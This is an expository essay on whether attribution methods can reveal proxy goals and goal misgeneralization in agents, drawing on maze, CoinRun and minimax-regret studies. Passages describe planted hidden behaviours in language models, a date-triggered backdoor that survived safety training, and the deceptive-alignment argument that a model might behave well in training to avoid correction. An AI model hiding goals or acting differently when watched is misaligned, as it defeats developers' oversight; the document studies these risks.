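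Planted behaviours may also be easier to locate inside a network. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that additional training on one behaviour changes only a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses this by comparing a model's weights before and after the additional training and keeping only the main direction of change. A proxy goal that developed throughout training might not be confined to such a small part, and there would probably be no earlier version of the model that differed only in that goal.

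The planted behaviours also showed in what the models did, whereas a proxy goal may not show until the situation changes. Some, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation, while others appeared only with certain topics or users. Most of the models could also describe their behaviour, and did so until the researchers trained them not to. Prefilling relies on this ability. The CoinRun agent could not describe anything, and a language model may be unable to describe a goal that nobody wrote down for it.

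The objective in the 2025 auditing game, pleasing a flawed reward model, is closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralization, because the reward was wrong. The biographies experiment, where attribution worked best, had training data more like that of goal misgeneralization, since every label was correct and gender and profession each explained all of them, but it involved no goal.

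## How far the comparison between shortcuts and proxy goals holds

Correct labels and correct rewards can both fit two rules equally well. The inference from shortcuts to proxy goals starts from this similarity and rests on three premises:

1. Training data usually leave several rules open.
2. Training tends to produce whichever of these rules is easiest to learn.
3. Attribution methods can show which rule a model has learned.

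If all three hold for agents, attribution could reveal a proxy goal before anyone deploys the agent.

Published work gives each premise some support, but the complete argument is an inference that does not appear in any of the works discussed here. Shah and colleagues come closest, suggesting that interpretability techniques could help developers select models that produce good outputs "for good reasons". One of the works they cite for this idea concerns bias in image-captioning models. However, they are writing about interpretability in general, not attribution maps, and they warn that training might then produce a model that also deceives the interpretability tools.

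### Several rules and the easiest one

The first premise is hard to dispute. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight by

score = a·cost + b·stops + c·night,

where "night" is 1 if any part of the journey is at night, and books the flight with the highest score. Alice dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, so her real weights are −1, −5 and −3. In both of the choices the assistant learned from, she picked a direct night flight over flights with a stop. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain these choices just as well, but an assistant with those weights favours expensive night flights. On the next list it books the flight Alice would like least.

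It is less clear whether training favours the easiest rule, or what "easiest" means. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to be easier to learn if it relies on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback than the intended goal. They compare this with evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about things like food and love.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from 2022, offers a geometrical reason why a network might learn a simpler goal than the intended one. Suppose a network has only three weights. If a rule fixes one weight, the networks that follow the rule form a surface. If it fixes two, they form a line, which a search is less likely to hit. "Go to the end of the level" presumably fixes fewer weights than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The post calls these ideas guesses, and a commenter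 suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses another rule of thumb, that models more readily learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. This is plausible, but it can't predict what the CoinRun agent would learn, because reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level both correlated perfectly with reward.

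### Is a shortcut a wrong goal?

Shah and colleagues treat shortcuts and proxy goals as one problem. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without further tuning, and they call a model capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new situation is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal. This definition doesn't require a series of actions, so they can apply it to image classifiers. They describe the husky classifier's goal as "detect snow" and the pneumonia network's goal as "detect hospital".

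The husky classifier fits this description well. The pneumonia network fits it less well, because it still ranked patients within each hospital better than chance, which a pure hospital detector could not do. The only capability that Shah and colleagues list for either classifier is "image feature detection". Nearly every image classifier seems to have this capability, so requiring a model to stay capable rules out very little.

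Langosco and colleagues consider the two problems similar but not identical. When a classifier gives a wrong answer, it is hard to say whether it lacks a skill or has the wrong aim. They argue that one can formally separate the two in reinforcement learning, where an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment works and its goal corresponds to a reward function. In their grid test, the paths to the target's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for the paths that imitated a loss of competence.

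Describing a classifier as having a goal adds almost nothing to predictions of its answers. Each image calls for one answer, and that answer doesn't affect the next image, so "aims to detect snow" predicts exactly the same answers as "answers 'wolf' when there is snow". For an agent, the two kinds of description can lead to different predictions. If a wall blocks the usual route to the corner, an agent with the goal of reaching the corner should find a way round, while a list of learned responses may not include one. This is why it matters that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* associates goal misgeneralization with shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies.

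Ngo and colleagues use a stricter definition of a goal, in which a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured outcome. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts. One estimates the current state, another predicts how actions will change it, and a reward model estimates how much reward each predicted state would bring. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts their results, and improves the sequences that score well.

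The comparison with classifiers looks best for an agent with a separate reward model, which takes in a state and produces a number, much as a classifier takes in an image and produces a score. Researchers could make attribution maps for the reward model, or test it on states with and without a coin. But the agents in CoinRun and the mazes have no separate reward model, and Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much networks like these plan internally.

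### Two policies in a corridor

A small example shows when an attribution map can distinguish a proxy from the intended goal. Suppose an agent in a corridor can step left or right. During training, it always starts at the left end, and the coin is always at the right end. Let R be 1 if there is a coin to the agent's right and 0 otherwise, and define L the same way for a coin to its left. In training, R is always 1 and L is always 0.

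Each policy steps right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−p)), where p is its preference for stepping right. One policy goes to the coin, and another goes right regardless of the coin. The table adds a third, which goes right whenever it detects a coin anywhere. The last column gives the attribution that Integrated Gradients would assign to the coin in training, with a coinless corridor as the baseline.

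| Policy | Formula for p | p, coin on right | p, no coin | p, coin on left | Attribution to the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 2R − 2L | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Go right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Go right if there is a coin | 2R + 2L | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In training, all three policies step right with 88% probability. The attribution map distinguishes "go to the coin" from "go right" because the coin is bright for "go to the coin" and dark for "go right".

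The map cannot distinguish "go to the coin" from "go right if there is a coin", since both give the coin an attribution of 2. Removing the coin doesn't separate them either, because both preferences fall to 0. This test can show that the agent's preference for going right depends on the coin, but not that the agent is aiming for it. The two policies differ only when the coin is on the left. L is always 0 in training, so training gives no reason to prefer 2R − 2L to 2R + 2L, even though the third policy may seem contrived.

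The ordinary gradient with respect to L is −2 for one policy and +2 for the other, so it would distinguish them here. This works only because the policies receive L directly as an input. A real agent has to recognize a coin from many pixels, and slightly changing a few pixels on the left would probably not produce anything it recognized as a coin.

### Goals that show over many steps

The agent in the corridor makes only one kind of decision, but most goals show up in how an agent's choices relate to each other. Shah and colleagues describe a game in which the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, a collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. Shields bring no reward directly, so they are worth collecting only while there are monsters.

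Shah and colleagues trained one agent on games of 25 steps, which nearly always had monsters in them, and another on games of 200 steps. They tested both on the 200-step games. Once the monsters were gone, the agent trained on short games kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

An attribution map from step ten would presumably highlight a nearby shield for all of these agents, and correctly, since collecting a shield is an instrumental step, useful for reaching another goal. The map wouldn't show whether an agent would still go for the shield if there were no monsters. Researchers could test this by erasing the monsters from the image and watching where the agent went, but they would think to do this only if they already suspected that it had learned to collect shields for their own sake.

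This problem may be worse for more capable systems. Ngo and colleagues discuss the argument that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Models with harmless and harmful goals could therefore both rely on information about money, and their attribution maps could look alike. Because many tasks require resources, training might also reinforce resource acquisition as a goal in itself.

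A proxy may also concern the same object as the intended goal but differ in degree. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared most of its environments completely. It then earned almost no reward for a long period before learning to leave enough trees standing. An attribution map would highlight trees under either strategy. Shah and colleagues identified the difference by testing how readily the agent chopped at each number of remaining trees.

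### Correlations that the agent creates

The copyright tags were in the horse photographs before anyone trained a classifier on them. An agent, however, partly determines what it observes, so its behaviour can create a misleading correlation that was not in the environment at first. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

In the paper's main example, the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start of a maze, but can remember it. It has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The agent gains 1 point for choosing the right goal, loses 1 point for choosing the wrong one, and loses 0.1 points for each step. A trained agent takes the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. From then on, its location indicates which goal is correct, so it no longer needs to remember the signal.

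Suau and colleagues describe the problem as a difference between observing and intervening. A well-trained agent goes to the green goal only after a green signal, so its reward is always +1 when we observe it there. If we put the agent there ourselves, its reward may be +1 or −1, depending on the signal. The location predicts the reward only while the agent follows its usual routes.

To test this, the researchers added ice to the middle of the maze, which made agents slip from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a common method that learns only from an agent's recent behaviour, could no longer choose the correct goal. Their performance on the icy maze improved early in training but declined as they settled into fixed routes. The original maze contained no confounders for a developer to find.

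It is unclear whether these agents had a wrong goal. After slipping, an agent could be aiming for whichever goal is on its current route, or it could be aiming for the goal that matches the signal and using its location to infer what the signal was. In either case, the agent would take the same actions, and an attribution map should highlight its location. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up study, describes such habits as shortcuts that work only on the agent's usual paths.

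Suau and colleagues visualized what the PPO agents had learned, which revealed the shortcut. They report that the policy ignored variables it needed. This gives some support to the third premise, but the researchers had designed the maze and knew that the signal mattered.

More varied experience also helped. A deep Q-network, which learns from a store of past experience, coped with the ice when it stored its last 100,000 steps but not when it stored only 10,000. Replacing 20% of the actions with random ones protected the PPO agents too. In another task, the agent had to fetch a key before walking down a corridor to a door, and random noise was not enough. That agent had learned to use its position in the corridor as a sign that it already had the key.

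### Recognizing the wrong feature

Even a complete and accurate description of a model's rule is useful only if someone can see what is wrong with the rule. The flight assistant is about as readable as a model can be, with only three named weights, and Alice could see at once that a positive weight on cost was a mistake. But an attribution map without signs would show the learned weights as 1, 5 and 2 and Alice's real ones as 1, 5 and 3, so the assistant's weights would look nearly right.

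With an agent, the suspicious feature is often one that a good agent would use too. A good CoinRun player has to move right in ordinary levels, whereas a horse classifier doesn't need a copyright tag. Shah and colleagues give a similar example with Gopher, a language model. Their prompt contained ten worked arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask for before answering. On problems with no unknowns, it still asked unnecessary questions, such as "What's 6?" The proxy goal was to ask at least one question before answering. Asking for a value was always correct in the worked problems, so even an accurate attribution would not have made those questions look wrong.

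People who didn't know what to look for mostly failed to reject classifiers with planted shortcuts, even when they had attribution maps. Recognizing a wrong goal seems even harder, because the viewer has to judge why a system acts as it does, not just which part of an image it relies on.

### Models that behave differently when tested

A classifier that relies on a copyright tag does so whether or not anyone is testing it. Ngo and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable model that knows it is in training might behave differently once deployed. If the model had a long-term goal that conflicted with its developers' aims, behaving well during training would serve that goal, because high reward would make people more likely to trust and deploy the model and would make training less likely to change its goal. They call this deceptive alignment.

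Much of this is an argument about future systems, though Ngo and colleagues cite some early evidence. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained language models to behave well when the date indicated training and badly when it indicated deployment. This behaviour often survived safety training in the largest models. Such a pattern can therefore persist, but because the researchers planted it, the experiment does not show how likely it is to develop by itself.

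Deceptive alignment would be a serious problem for attribution, since a model could give a correct answer for the wrong reason without using any wrong feature of the question. The words that make the answer correct would probably have high attribution, whatever purpose the answer served. But Shah and colleagues point out that a deceptive model must in some sense know that its actions are not what people intended, and interpretability methods might find that knowledge inside the network. An ordinary shortcut requires no such knowledge, since a classifier can rely on snow without representing that snow is the wrong cue.

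### Predicting preferences from an agent's training

Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained some of them again with a different object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with new colours or shapes, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 mazes per pair.

The agents had something like stable preferences in situations that training had never covered. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, Brown and Young gave every object a score based on some of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Stable preferences don't require an internally represented goal, because an agent that heads for whatever most resembles its training target would have them too.

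Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. The agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line seems to be an exception, but it often could not see the line. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second stage, even for features that the object used in the second stage did not have.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model. Each feature of an object contributes to its value, and the probability of choosing object A over object B is

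1 / (1 + e^(v_B − v_A)),

where v_A and v_B are the two values. Training raises the value of the goal object to a certain level, and the more salient features gain most of the increase.

Suppose this level is 5 and shapes gain value four times as fast as colours. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. A second stage then trains the agent on a red ring. "Red" already contributes 1, so the red ring's total value rises by only 4, with 3.2 going to "ring" and 0.8 to "red". "Cross" still has a value of 4. The agent should therefore choose a blue cross over a blue ring about 69% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only rings.

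Attribution maps from the second stage could easily fail to show this preference, because those mazes contain no crosses. Maps of untagged images were also poor at showing that a classifier relied on a tag. Someone who knew about the agent's earlier training would at least have a reason to test it with a cross.

The full model had 57 parameters, which all 298 agents shared. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents. The study covered one type of network, one training method and one kind of maze, and the preference for shape may be specific to convolutional networks.

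### Finding the levels that separate two goals

Developers can also try to prevent a proxy goal by training on situations where it fails. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there can do worse on the intended goal. If cheese is usually in the corner of a maze, a level with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing.

Suppose that returns in each level range from 0 to at most 1, and that a fraction α of the training levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. The average return of a policy that pursues the proxy is then at most α below the best possible. If training stops at any policy within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the policy that pursues the proxy. The same arithmetic applies to the classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows, so the comparison between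 shortcuts and proxy goals is almost exact for this part of the argument.

The paper's remedy is to train against the worst case instead of the average. An agent's regret in a level is

regret = best possible return − the agent's return.

Suppose 1% of levels have the cheese away from the corner, and an agent that ignores the cheese has a regret of 1 in those levels and 0 in the others. Its average regret is only 0.01, but its worst-case regret is 1. A second program, the adversary, therefore searches for levels with high regret and gives them to the agent for further training. The paper proves that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum comes within ε of the best possible return after the distribution shift, if the new levels are among those the adversary can choose.

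Experiments in three simple maze games gave mostly similar results. With randomly sampled levels, agents learned the proxy in two of the games unless about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the true goal. In the third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough. Every version of the adversarial method worked at 1% in the game with cheese in the corner. The best version, which could also edit levels and knew the highest possible return in each, worked in all three games at every nonzero rate tested, down to 0.001%.

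That version used information that a developer usually lacks. When the method had to estimate the highest possible return from the agent's past results, it did worse than random sampling in a game with keys and chests. Agents rarely achieved high returns in the distinguishing levels of that game, so the adversary underestimated regret there. If no training level was distinguishing, the method worked only if its edits could create such a level.

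Unlike an attribution map, this method doesn't require anyone to guess the proxy or interpret what the network has learned. But it needs a simulator that can produce situations where the proxy fails, and a reward that is still correct in them. For a CoinRun agent, that means a level generator that can move the coin. Real tasks may not have an equivalent, and developers would then still need some way to suspect a proxy goal from the agent's ordinary behaviour.
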